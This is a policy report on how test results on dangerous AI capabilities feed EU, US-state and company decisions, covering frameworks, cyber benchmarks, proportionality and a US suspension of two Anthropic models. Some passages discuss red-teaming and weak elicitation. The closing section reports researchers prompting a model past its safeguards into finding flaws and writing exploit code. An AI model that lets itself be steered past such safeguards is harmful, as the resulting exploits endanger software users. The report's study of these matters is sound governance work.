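artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the duties that follow from classification. The provider has to evaluate its model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It also has to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

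To judge compliance, the Commission needs to know how the provider tested the model and what it did about the results. A provider can break its duties by failing to test even a weak model properly, and having a model that outscores every virologist doesn't in itself break them. The Commission could learn little about Anthropic's compliance from AISI's April result alone, in which Mythos Preview finished the simulated network attack The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Such a result would matter much more if the provider's own tests had found that the model couldn't attack a network at all, because the gap would suggest that the provider had elicited the model's abilities poorly.

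The Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that this leaves providers to define and carry out evaluation while the methods are still in dispute. They also see a reason to leave the tests unspecified, since detailed rules would soon be obsolete. For example, if a 2024 law had named a virology test and a passing score, that score would probably be useless for ruling out danger from today's best models.

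The AI Office needs less evidence to open an evaluation than to prove a violation. *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered isn't enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Act names one trigger, a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level to issue an alert.

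AISI's April result could well justify opening an evaluation. It left open whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network, which is a reason to investigate. The panel can also send an alert because it suspects that a model meets the conditions for classification, but Article 92 doesn't single out that kind of alert. Evidence that a model now matches the most capable models may be enough to classify it without indicating a concrete risk.

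The European Commission can ask for far better access than most outside evaluators get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request a model's weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that tracks the evaluators. With the weights, evaluators could retrain the model, which would make a low score better evidence of safety.

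### Requiring changes to a model

Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest powers over a model. It can request that a provider mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores any of these requests can be fined.

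On a plain reading, AISI's April result couldn't support a request for mitigation, because it didn't come from an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission would first have to run its own tests or appoint experts to run them. Those tests would need to cover safeguards and access limits as well as the bare model, because a concern about systemic risk in the EU is hard to substantiate if the tests leave those out.

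The clause on restriction and withdrawal is less clear. It doesn't mention an evaluation and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, withdrawing a model could then take less evidence than adding a filter to it, which would be odd and hard to defend under the EU's general principle of proportionality. But the wording leaves room for argument, and a provider facing withdrawal would use that ambiguity.

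Another clause lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate. The Commission therefore can't use this clause to address poor testing, although it can pursue a fine for it.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The implementing regulation requires both an urgent risk of serious damage and a finding that, at first sight, the provider has infringed the Act. An alarming test score can help establish only the risk. If the provider had tested the model well, reported the result honestly and added reasonable protections, the Commission might have no grounds for finding an infringement.

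These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which describes technical dialogues with providers as the preferred first step. The July changes to the Act delayed other duties but not those on general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If a provider offers to reduce a risk during a structured dialogue under Article 93, the Commission can make the offer binding. A test result could therefore lead to new safeguards without anyone having to decide whether it raised a serious and substantiated concern.

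### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet Article 55, at least until a formal European standard replaces it. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code. Those that haven't must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

Under the Code, each provider writes its own thresholds. Signatories agree in Commitment 4, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, to specify criteria for acceptable systemic risk, determine whether their model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing or releasing it. For each risk, a provider normally defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. A provider may add other measures, such as risk estimates.

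The provider must also apply a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after testing and safeguards that work less well than expected. For example, a provider might define a tier as finishing a range like The Last Ones in half of all attempts, but treat the tier as reached at 25 per cent. A model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts would then count as having reached it.

This margin protects fairly well against bad luck. A model whose true success rate is 50 per cent would finish two or fewer of ten attempts, and so fall below the line, only about 5 per cent of the time. The margin protects much less well against poor elicitation. If the evaluators' tools halved the model's success rate, it would fall below the line more than half the time, and running more attempts wouldn't correct for the poor tools.

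CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires them to decide in advance, so that they can't relax their limits when a valuable model exceeds them. This is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the limits are sensible. Two companies could get the same result, follow the Code, and reach opposite decisions about release.

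The Code is stricter about methods. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to using methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider can therefore use an easy knowledge test to rule out the risk from a weak model that fails it, but has to use a more advanced method if the model passes. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) note in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that the Code also requires evaluations to address specific risk scenarios and match the model's expected use. No score would meet these requirements if the evaluation had no threat model.

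### California, New York and Illinois

American states rely more heavily on developers' own rules. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they test for those capabilities and what protections they apply. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment.

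The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. A model must be foreseeably able to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. This definition mainly determines which dangers the framework has to cover. It isn't a complete risk threshold, because it doesn't set a probability above which a developer must hold a model back.

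California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to follow the published framework and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but releasing a model that is too dangerous is not a violation.

This changes what a test result can prove. Suppose a company's framework promises stricter safeguards for any model that beats human experts on a virology test. The company then releases a model without strengthening its safeguards, though the model beat the experts by as much as Mythos Preview did. To prove a violation, the attorney general needs the framework, the score, the date of the test and a record of the safeguards. She doesn't have to prove that the model could help anyone make a weapon, and proof that it couldn't is no defense.

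If the framework instead promises only to weigh all the evidence and apply suitable protections, the same score proves almost nothing, because it doesn't conflict with any commitment. The attorney general would have to find that the company never weighed the evidence, or that it misled the public about what it found. An outside evaluation can help support a charge of misleading the public. If a developer claimed that its model couldn't attack networks and AISI later found that it could, the attorney general would have a reason to ask what the developer knew.

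Developers have a legal incentive to write vague frameworks because precise ones are easier to break. They can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. However, legislators can see when a framework is vague and can respond.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the approach as a way to learn. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, which can inform later laws. On this view, the test results matter more for deciding what to regulate next than for any decision about the current model. This works only if companies publish enough detail for officials to compare them, which is another reason to object to vague frameworks.

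California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill its legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To enforce that ban, the state would have needed evidence about the model's danger, such as uplift trials, safeguard tests and a threat model. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, so the state now needs evidence mainly about the developer's conduct. The same is true of Illinois's SB 315 to the extent that it follows California's design.

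States have few people who could judge whether a model is dangerous, but lawyers can readily compare a company's conduct with its promises. If a law only checks promises, though, a company that keeps weak ones avoids penalties even if its model is dangerous. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission both check a provider's conduct under Article 55 and investigate the danger itself under Article 92.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and a hardened network

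OpenAI's main policy for dangerous capabilities is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one rated Critical could open up new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, so the rating affects what OpenAI's own staff may do with it.

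A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. The framework doesn't set a test score for either criterion.

AISI's result on Zero Energy, the network with stronger security, shows how much a score can help establish that a model meets this threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. Even allowing for luck, its true success rate there is very probably above 70 per cent, which is strong evidence that the model can attack at least one fairly hardened target from beginning to end.

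Someone still has to judge whether a simulated network counts as a hardened target when no people are defending it, whether the model's unplanned foothold inside the network matters, and whether the attacks were new or only skilful combinations of known ones. More attempts on Zero Energy wouldn't settle these questions. A range with live defenders would help with the first question, and a review of the attack logs by experienced attackers would help with the last.

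Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides without needing the agreement of any outside body.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risks into two levels, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. The levels require different evidence because each concerns a different kind of attacker. For CB-1, the main worry is people with limited training, who need the model to explain laboratory work. For CB-2, it is a well-resourced team that already has scientists but lacks a few very rare specialists.

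Mythos Preview's high virology score bears mostly on the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed it, partly because the model could give specific, actionable information that could save even experts a lot of time, according to *RSP Evaluations*, the online summary of the company's report. The test's questions concern laboratory problems that virologists already know how to solve, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could help design a weapon that nobody has made.

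Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5. Once a model is treated as CB-1, a few more points on a virology test don't change its protections, and the remaining question is whether it has reached CB-2.

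Judging whether the strongest models cross a threshold has become difficult. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Those two statements are compatible only because of how Anthropic words the threshold. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies, Anthropic's policy used to describe CB-2 as helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Version 3.3 describes a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, a change Anthropic calls a clarification.

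A model that significantly helps such a team but can't replace its best specialists is below the new threshold and arguably above the old one. The new wording may be better, since almost any good scientific tool gives a team of experts some help. But the example shows that a threshold's wording can affect the outcome as much as the test results do. A regulator relying on the determination should ask Anthropic how Mythos 5 would fare under both versions.

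The evidence on CB-2 also comes mostly from people rather than automated tests. MCNAIR's independent *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic's conclusion about this later model depends mainly on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model fell short in strategic judgement, original ideas at an expert's level, and technical advice with the right degree of confidence. As far as MCNAIR knows, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May.

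These failures are relevant because a model with poor strategic judgement can't replace a leading specialist who has it. They are less reassuring about what a real team could do with the model, since the team could supply much of the judgement itself and use the model for the narrower work it excels at. The team could also spend months learning to get good answers, which few red-teamers can do. No score in the evaluation measures how much difference this would make, so Anthropic has to judge it.

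The company sometimes compares a new model with an earlier one instead. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 didn't advance beyond its most capable model in the areas its policy covers. This saves effort, and the comparison is often easier to support than a claim about how dangerous the new model is in absolute terms. However, any mistake in the assessment of the earlier model carries over to the new one. The new model must also be no better at the specific dangerous task, since a model can be weaker overall and still be stronger in virology.

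### Compute, capability or risk

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply and the hardest to dispute. A company can calculate how many operations training will use before it begins, when there is no model to test. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and users can improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it work for longer. Compute thresholds are therefore most useful for deciding who has to run tests, as in California, and would be a bad basis for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

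Capability thresholds relate more directly to the danger, and evaluators can gather direct evidence of whether a model meets them. But the same capability leads to different amounts of harm in different circumstances. A rule based on capability alone would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, despite their different safeguards and users.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they define directly how much harm, or what chance of it, is too much. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

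In the invented example with 20 groups of attackers, a limit of $50 million in added damage corresponds to a success rate of 7 per cent. Suppose experts think that attackers would succeed that often with a model that finishes The Last Ones half the time. The company can then make that completion rate its capability threshold and test each new model against it, without asking the experts for another estimate.

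The threshold is right only while the assumptions behind it hold. If the model attracts another 10 groups, a success rate of 4.7 per cent is enough to exceed the limit, so a weaker model would be too dangerous. Better network defences would have the opposite effect. A company that never revisits the calculation will have a capability threshold that no longer matches the level of risk it chose to accept. This is a good reason to publish the calculation along with the threshold.

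The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reached a similar view after bringing together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It favours numerical risk tiers because they show how a capability relates to expected harm. Where numbers aren't feasible, it recommends a systematic qualitative analysis of the risk. That seems right for biological attacks, where evidence is especially thin.

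Koessler and her colleagues also thought that regulators were ultimately the most appropriate bodies to set risk thresholds. If a company accepts too much risk, the public bears most of the harm, while the company gets much of the benefit. The Code of Practice and SB 53 instead leave the company to decide how much risk to impose on other people, which is a value judgment that no capability evaluation can settle.

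### Fixed scores and overall judgement

Some thresholds could be a number on a named test. An outsider could then check the result, and a company couldn't easily explain it away. Anthropic set such a limit, 2.8, in its 2025 uplift trial, but the result was too imprecise to show whether Opus 4 was above or below it.

A policy that sets a threshold score also needs to specify how the score is calculated. If a policy had set a threshold at a time horizon of 24 hours, METR's choice of how to count cheating would have decided whether GPT-5.6 Sol was above or below it. A company that could choose the method after seeing the results could in effect choose whether its model crossed the threshold.

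Fixed scores also become less informative as models improve, and a company can train a model towards a known test. Anthropic has moved away from fixed scores. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*. It also requires regular reports on the combined risks of all the company's models. Mythos Preview saturated many of the tests, according to the same summary, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement.

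An overall judgement can draw on evidence that no single test captures. For example, Anthropic said that Opus 5 wasn't close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. People who work with the model every day may know more about this than any benchmark could show. But outsiders can't check such a statement the way they can check a score, and it comes from employees of a company that wants to sell the model.

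A company can set a threshold score on an easy rule-out test in advance and release any model that scores below it without much debate. A score above the threshold should trigger a closer look but not determine whether the company releases the model.

For models above the line, the company should say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, as the STREAM reporting standard asks. An outside reviewer could then examine the reasoning about CB-2, for instance by asking how well a red team would have had to do for Anthropic to decide that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

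## How should a regulator choose which evaluation to require?

Because the EU's AI Act doesn't name the tests that companies must run, the European Commission has to work out how much testing it can reasonably demand. A weak test may miss a danger, while an elaborate one may take a company a lot of time and reveal little more than a simpler one would. EU law handles such trade-offs through the principle of proportionality, which binds the Commission in everything it does. Mougan and colleagues set out what the principle could mean for AI evaluations in a short article in *Science* in February 2026.

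The article grew out of workshops that the Commission's AI Office organised. Its two lead authors work at the Office but wrote in a personal capacity, so the article isn't Commission policy.

### Suitable, necessary and balanced

Under EU law, a measure must be suitable, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and is at least minimally effective. Mougan and colleagues define an evaluation's effectiveness as its informational value, or how much it reveals about the risk it is supposed to assess. They propose four criteria for judging this value.

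| Criterion | What it requires | A cyber test that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human behaviour | A puzzle with one tidy solution |
| Sensitive | The test can detect meaningful changes in performance | A test that every recent model passes, or that every model fails |
| Specific | The test is closely tied to the risk in question | A general programming exam |
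| Rigorous | The test follows measurement science, so its results are valid and reliable | A handful of tasks, some of them broken |

These criteria are matters of degree, and a test can meet them for one model but not for another.

A measure must also be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would be equally effective. The burden of an evaluation includes the money, computing and staff time needed to develop and run it. It also includes intrusiveness, such as requiring access to a model's weights or disrupting a service that people are using.

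Finally, the burden of the evaluation must not clearly outweigh its benefit. This depends on how dangerous the model appears to be, how large the provider is and how it plans to release the model. The provider's own choices also matter. For example, a provider that schedules a release for next week can't easily object that a month of testing would delay it.

Taking a provider's size into account is fair to small companies, but a small company's model can do as much harm as a large company's. If a company with a dangerous model can't afford a demanding test, the regulator could run the test itself instead of accepting a weaker one.

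### The frontier of effectiveness and burden

Mougan and colleagues picture the choice as a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each evaluation method is a curve, because running it with more tasks or better tools increases both its effectiveness and its burden. The best available choices form a frontier, where no other evaluation is at least as effective for less burden.

In an invented example, a regulator rates four tests out of 100 for effectiveness and considers any test below 40 unsuitable.

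| Test | Effectiveness | Burden in staff days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 30 | 2 | Unsuitable |
| X | 55 | 10 | On the frontier |
| Y | 50 | 15 | Unnecessary, because X is more effective and less burdensome |
| Z | 80 | 60 | On the frontier |

A regulator choosing between X and Z might require X for a model that seems weak and Z for one that has already done well on other cyber tests.

In practice, nobody can rate a test's effectiveness with one number. One test may be more realistic and another more rigorous, and Mougan and colleagues accept that comparing them takes a value judgement as well as measurement. The necessity requirement therefore rules out few tests, because few are worse than a rival in every respect. In the article's own example, all three methods meet the requirement. The regulator then has to rely on balancing, for which the article offers considerations but no method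 of calculation.

### Three ways to test for the same danger

In the example, an attacker uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. All three methods give a model repeated chances to work on flawed software in a controlled environment.

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tests models on a version of the Nginx web server in which a US government competition planted 14 flaws. The model receives the flawed files and the type of error it has to trigger, and it gets up to 15 attempts at each flaw. Mavroudis also co-wrote the *Science* article.

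*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) includes 25 real systems with 40 flaws that earned their finders rewards of $10 to $30,485. Models have to find a flaw, exploit it or repair it. Evaluators can make the task harder by giving the model less information, from a full report of the flaw to only the code.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. In the main task, the model receives the code and a short description of a flaw. It must write an input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one.

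| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 14, planted | 40, real | 1,507, real |
| Best early result | 13 of 14 | 12.5 per cent of flaws found, 67.5 per cent exploited, 90 per cent repaired | 22 per cent |
| Margin of error at a score of 50 per cent | 26 points | 15 points | 2.5 points |
| Main burden | At most about $330 to test one model | Setting up and running many systems | About $3,000 for a full run |

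The margins of error come from a standard formula, in which p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The formula assumes that each flaw is drawn independently from a large pool of similar flaws. Many of CyberGym's flaws come from the same few projects, so its true margin of error is probably somewhat wider.

Mougan and colleagues see HonestCyberEval as a screening test. Because it helps the model so much, failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger. They value BountyBench for its realism and range of difficulty, and CyberGym for its size, which makes it more sensitive and statistically stronger.

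In CyberGym's main task, the model starts with the flaw's rough location and only has to cause a crash, so it is too generous to call CyberGym a highly realistic end-to-end test of finding and exploiting flaws. Wang and colleagues list exploitation as future work and note that CyberGym covers mainly memory errors in C and C++ programs. BountyBench tests exploitation and covers a wider range of flaws, so it may be the more specific test for this scenario despite its smaller size. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor published in June, extends the method to finding and repairing flaws.

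CyberGym does have a setting in which the model gets no description. In a related exercise, Wang and colleagues let models search current software for unknown flaws. GPT-5 found 22, and GPT-4.1, which also scored lower on the main task, found seven. The researchers take this as evidence that CyberGym scores predict real ability, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence. Searching current software matches the attacker's task more closely than the benchmark does, but evaluators then have to report each new flaw and keep it secret until someone fixes it.

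### When to move to a harder test, and when to stop

Mougan and colleagues recommend testing in tiers. The regulator starts with a cheap test and requires a more demanding one only if the result is inconclusive, if the test is saturated, or if the model seems dangerous. In the cyber example, the regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and then, if needed, BountyBench or CyberGym.

Suppose a model solves none of HonestCyberEval's 14 problems. Its true success rate on similar problems is very probably below 19 per cent, and it would presumably do worse if it had to find the flawed files itself. The regulator could reasonably stop testing there if the evaluators had drawn out the model's full ability, but they may not have. Ristea and Mavroudis found that o1-preview at first refused some tasks that it later solved. On a sample of CyberGym tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 7.7 to 22 per cent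 when it did more reasoning. A regulator that stopped after the run with less reasoning would have greatly underestimated the model.

Screening is more burdensome than the cost of a run suggests. To rely on a model's failure, the regulator may need the provider to supply a version without refusals, which is more intrusive than testing the public version.

Suppose another model solves seven of the 14. The regulator learns little from that and moves to BountyBench. If the model can exploit flaws only after reading a full report, it mainly threatens organisations that haven't fixed known flaws. If it also finds flaws given only the code, it fits the scenario of an attacker looking for unknown flaws. The best result for finding flaws in 2025 was 5 out of 40, which is consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 26 per cent. A regulator that needed a more precise figure would have reason to require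 CyberGym.

A regulator might not need to run all of CyberGym. A 300-task sample would cost roughly $600 if each task costs the same, with a margin of error of about 6 points. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training cyber models, describes using only 200 cases because running the full set at every stage of development took too many resources. Spending another $2,400 on the remaining tasks is worthwhile only if the sample's result is close to a score that would change the regulator's decision.

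The regulator should skip the first tier for the strongest current models. A model from 2024 solved 13 of HonestCyberEval's 14 problems, and the solutions have been public since then, so later models may have seen them in training. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that saturated tests did not show how much better the released version of Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Even ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build complete exploits, can no longer measure improvement beyond the best models, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent.

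The security company Irregular runs a harder test, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. FrontierCyber can therefore still measure progress. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the *Science* article, declares an equity interest in Irregular, and a regulator should consider such interests before it makes a company's test compulsory. Another option is *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests attacks on web applications and what a model does once it is inside a network, but leaves out phishing and attacks through suppliers.

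In this scheme, the regulator stops when it is confident enough in its risk estimate. Mougan and colleagues don't say how confident it must be, but they say the precautionary principle, which is also binding in EU law, gives considerable weight to continuing until confidence is adequate.

All three tests in their example are cheap for any company that can afford to train a model above the EU's compute threshold. The choice is harder for more demanding evaluations, such as the eight-week laboratory trial or the Zero Energy network. A regulator can't just require the stronger test as a precaution, because it may delay a release for months or produce results too late to affect it.

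### A test can reveal more about a risk without changing what to do

The four criteria measure what a test reveals about a risk. They don't include whether the result could change a decision.

Suppose a regulator can accept the current safeguards on a provider's model, require stronger ones or keep the model off the market. It would require stronger safeguards for any model that solves more than 30 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym. It would keep the model off the market only if skilled testers could regularly get past the stronger safeguards.

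The model solves 60 per cent of a 300-task sample, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A full run would be more rigorous than the sample and just as realistic, sensitive and specific. It would improve the estimate of the risk but would not change which of the three actions the regulator takes. The score is very unlikely to fall near 30 per cent, so the regulator will require stronger safeguards whatever the full run finds. The full run also could not justify keeping the model off the market, because that decision depends on how well the safeguards work.

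Skilled people could spend a few days attacking the safeguards, and the results could change the decision. Such a test could also score well on the four criteria, since Mougan and colleagues want evaluations to consider how a provider deploys its model. But the criteria give the regulator no reason to prefer this test to running another 1,207 CyberGym tasks.

The same gap affects when to stop testing. Suppose a regulator's limit is $50 million of added damage a year, and it estimates that a model would add between $5 million and $40 million. The regulator can stop testing despite the wide range, because all of it is below the limit. If the estimate is instead $48 million to $52 million, it is far more precise, but another test might still be worthwhile because the limit falls within that range. A regulator that tests until it is confident about the size of the risk may test too much in the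 first case and too little in the second.

To close the gap, the regulator would have to define the decision before choosing the test, including which actions are available, who can take them and by when. It would also have to estimate roughly which results would support each action. A test's effectiveness would then be its value of information for that decision, so the frontier would differ for each body. The effectiveness of the full CyberGym run would fall to zero for this regulator, but the run might still be useful to a company choosing between two similar models.

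This takes information evaluators don't have, such as how much people would lose if the model stayed off the market. Mougan and colleagues also have a reasonable defence, because the AI Act makes providers assess and mitigate risks. The results therefore inform companies' choices as well as the Commission's, and nobody can list all those choices in advance. That is a good enough reason to require a test that costs a few thousand dollars. But before requiring an eight-week trial, the Commission should be able to name at least one decision the result could change.

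### How drug and environmental regulators begin with the decision

Other regulators have more experience of planning evidence around a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed an approach for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). Companies would first define the "question of interest", the specific question or decision that the AI will help with. They would then define the "context of use", which covers what the AI will do and what other evidence they will consider alongside it.

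In one of the FDA's invented examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use AI to decide which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. The question of interest is which participants are at low risk. The AI's influence on the decision is high because nothing else will be used to answer that question, and the consequence of a wrong decision is high because someone could die. The FDA combines influence and consequence into a rating of model risk. The rating is high in this example, so the FDA expects stronger evidence that the AI is reliable.

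In the other example, AI checks images of drug vials for the right fill level. A mistake would still be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means. The AI therefore has little influence, and the model risk is medium.

In the FDA's examples, AI is the instrument used to judge a drug, but when a regulator judges an AI model, the instrument is the evaluation. The question of interest might be whether a model needs stronger cyber safeguards before release, and the context of use would specify whether CyberGym is the only evidence or one of several kinds.

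Under this approach, the cheapest test in a tiered system can be the most important to get right. A harmless model that passes HonestCyberEval is only tested further, but if a dangerous model fails it, testing stops and no other evidence will correct the mistake. The regulator should therefore check the first test's failures with particular care.

*Science and Decisions*, a 2009 US National Research Council report on assessing health and environmental risks, recommended that officials first identify the options for dealing with a problem, then design the risk assessment to help compare them. Under this approach, officials choosing between two sets of safeguards for an AI model would plan to test the model with each set, instead of measuring only how capable it is without either.

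The FDA's guidance doesn't appear to be final. In March 2026, the agency's website still listed it as a draft not for implementation, and there has been no sign of a final version since. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that several of the people behind the agency's AI plans had left, including its commissioner and chief AI officer.

The idea of a context of use has spread. It is one of ten principles in the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, which the agency wrote with its European counterpart. The FDA also uses it in a draft on alternatives to animal testing. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), developers have to say which decision a method will support, and a method that hasn't been formally validated may still be good enough for some decisions. The FDA also warns that accepting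 a method in one review doesn't mean approving it in general. AI regulators could give the same warning, since a company may cite a test that was adequate for one release as if it were adequate for all of them.

### Where the comparison fails

A drug company can describe its context of use narrowly because it controls how it uses the AI. If the AI checks the fill level of vials with a camera, it also doesn't have to handle vials that change in response to the inspection. A general-purpose model, by contrast, has millions of users with different aims, some of whom will look for ways around its safeguards.

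The answers in the FDA's examples are also checkable, because the manufacturer can measure the vials and the company can see which participants had the reaction. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have no such way to check their answers.

Legal powers also differ. A company generally can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so the FDA can wait for the evidence before deciding. Most bodies that test AI models don't have this power. Planning a test around the available options is less useful to a body whose main option is to publish the result.

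The FDA itself has trouble applying its usual methods to generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use the technology, summarised in Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency warns that the limits of a device's intended use may be unclear and that testing every kind of input and output may be impractical. It is considering tests of general competence instead, partly modelled on how doctors qualify, followed by checks in realistic clinical conditions.

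It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. An AI regulator could make a similar trade for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

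## Did the evidence fit the decision when the US suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The US government has no general power to hold back an AI model until its developer supplies evidence, as the FDA does with new drugs. In June 2026 it used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models already in use, after a report that people could get past the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5. Whether the report justified the suspension depends on what attackers could have done with Fable 5 that they couldn't do without it.

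Much of the public technical record comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in getting the suspension lifted. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, wouldn't discuss it, and the officials who described it to reporters gave few technical details.

### The release, the suspension and the return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

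*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass within days and that Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed just after 5 p.m. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,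 so by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the bypass showed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Users could therefore elicit some behaviour that the safeguards normally blocked.

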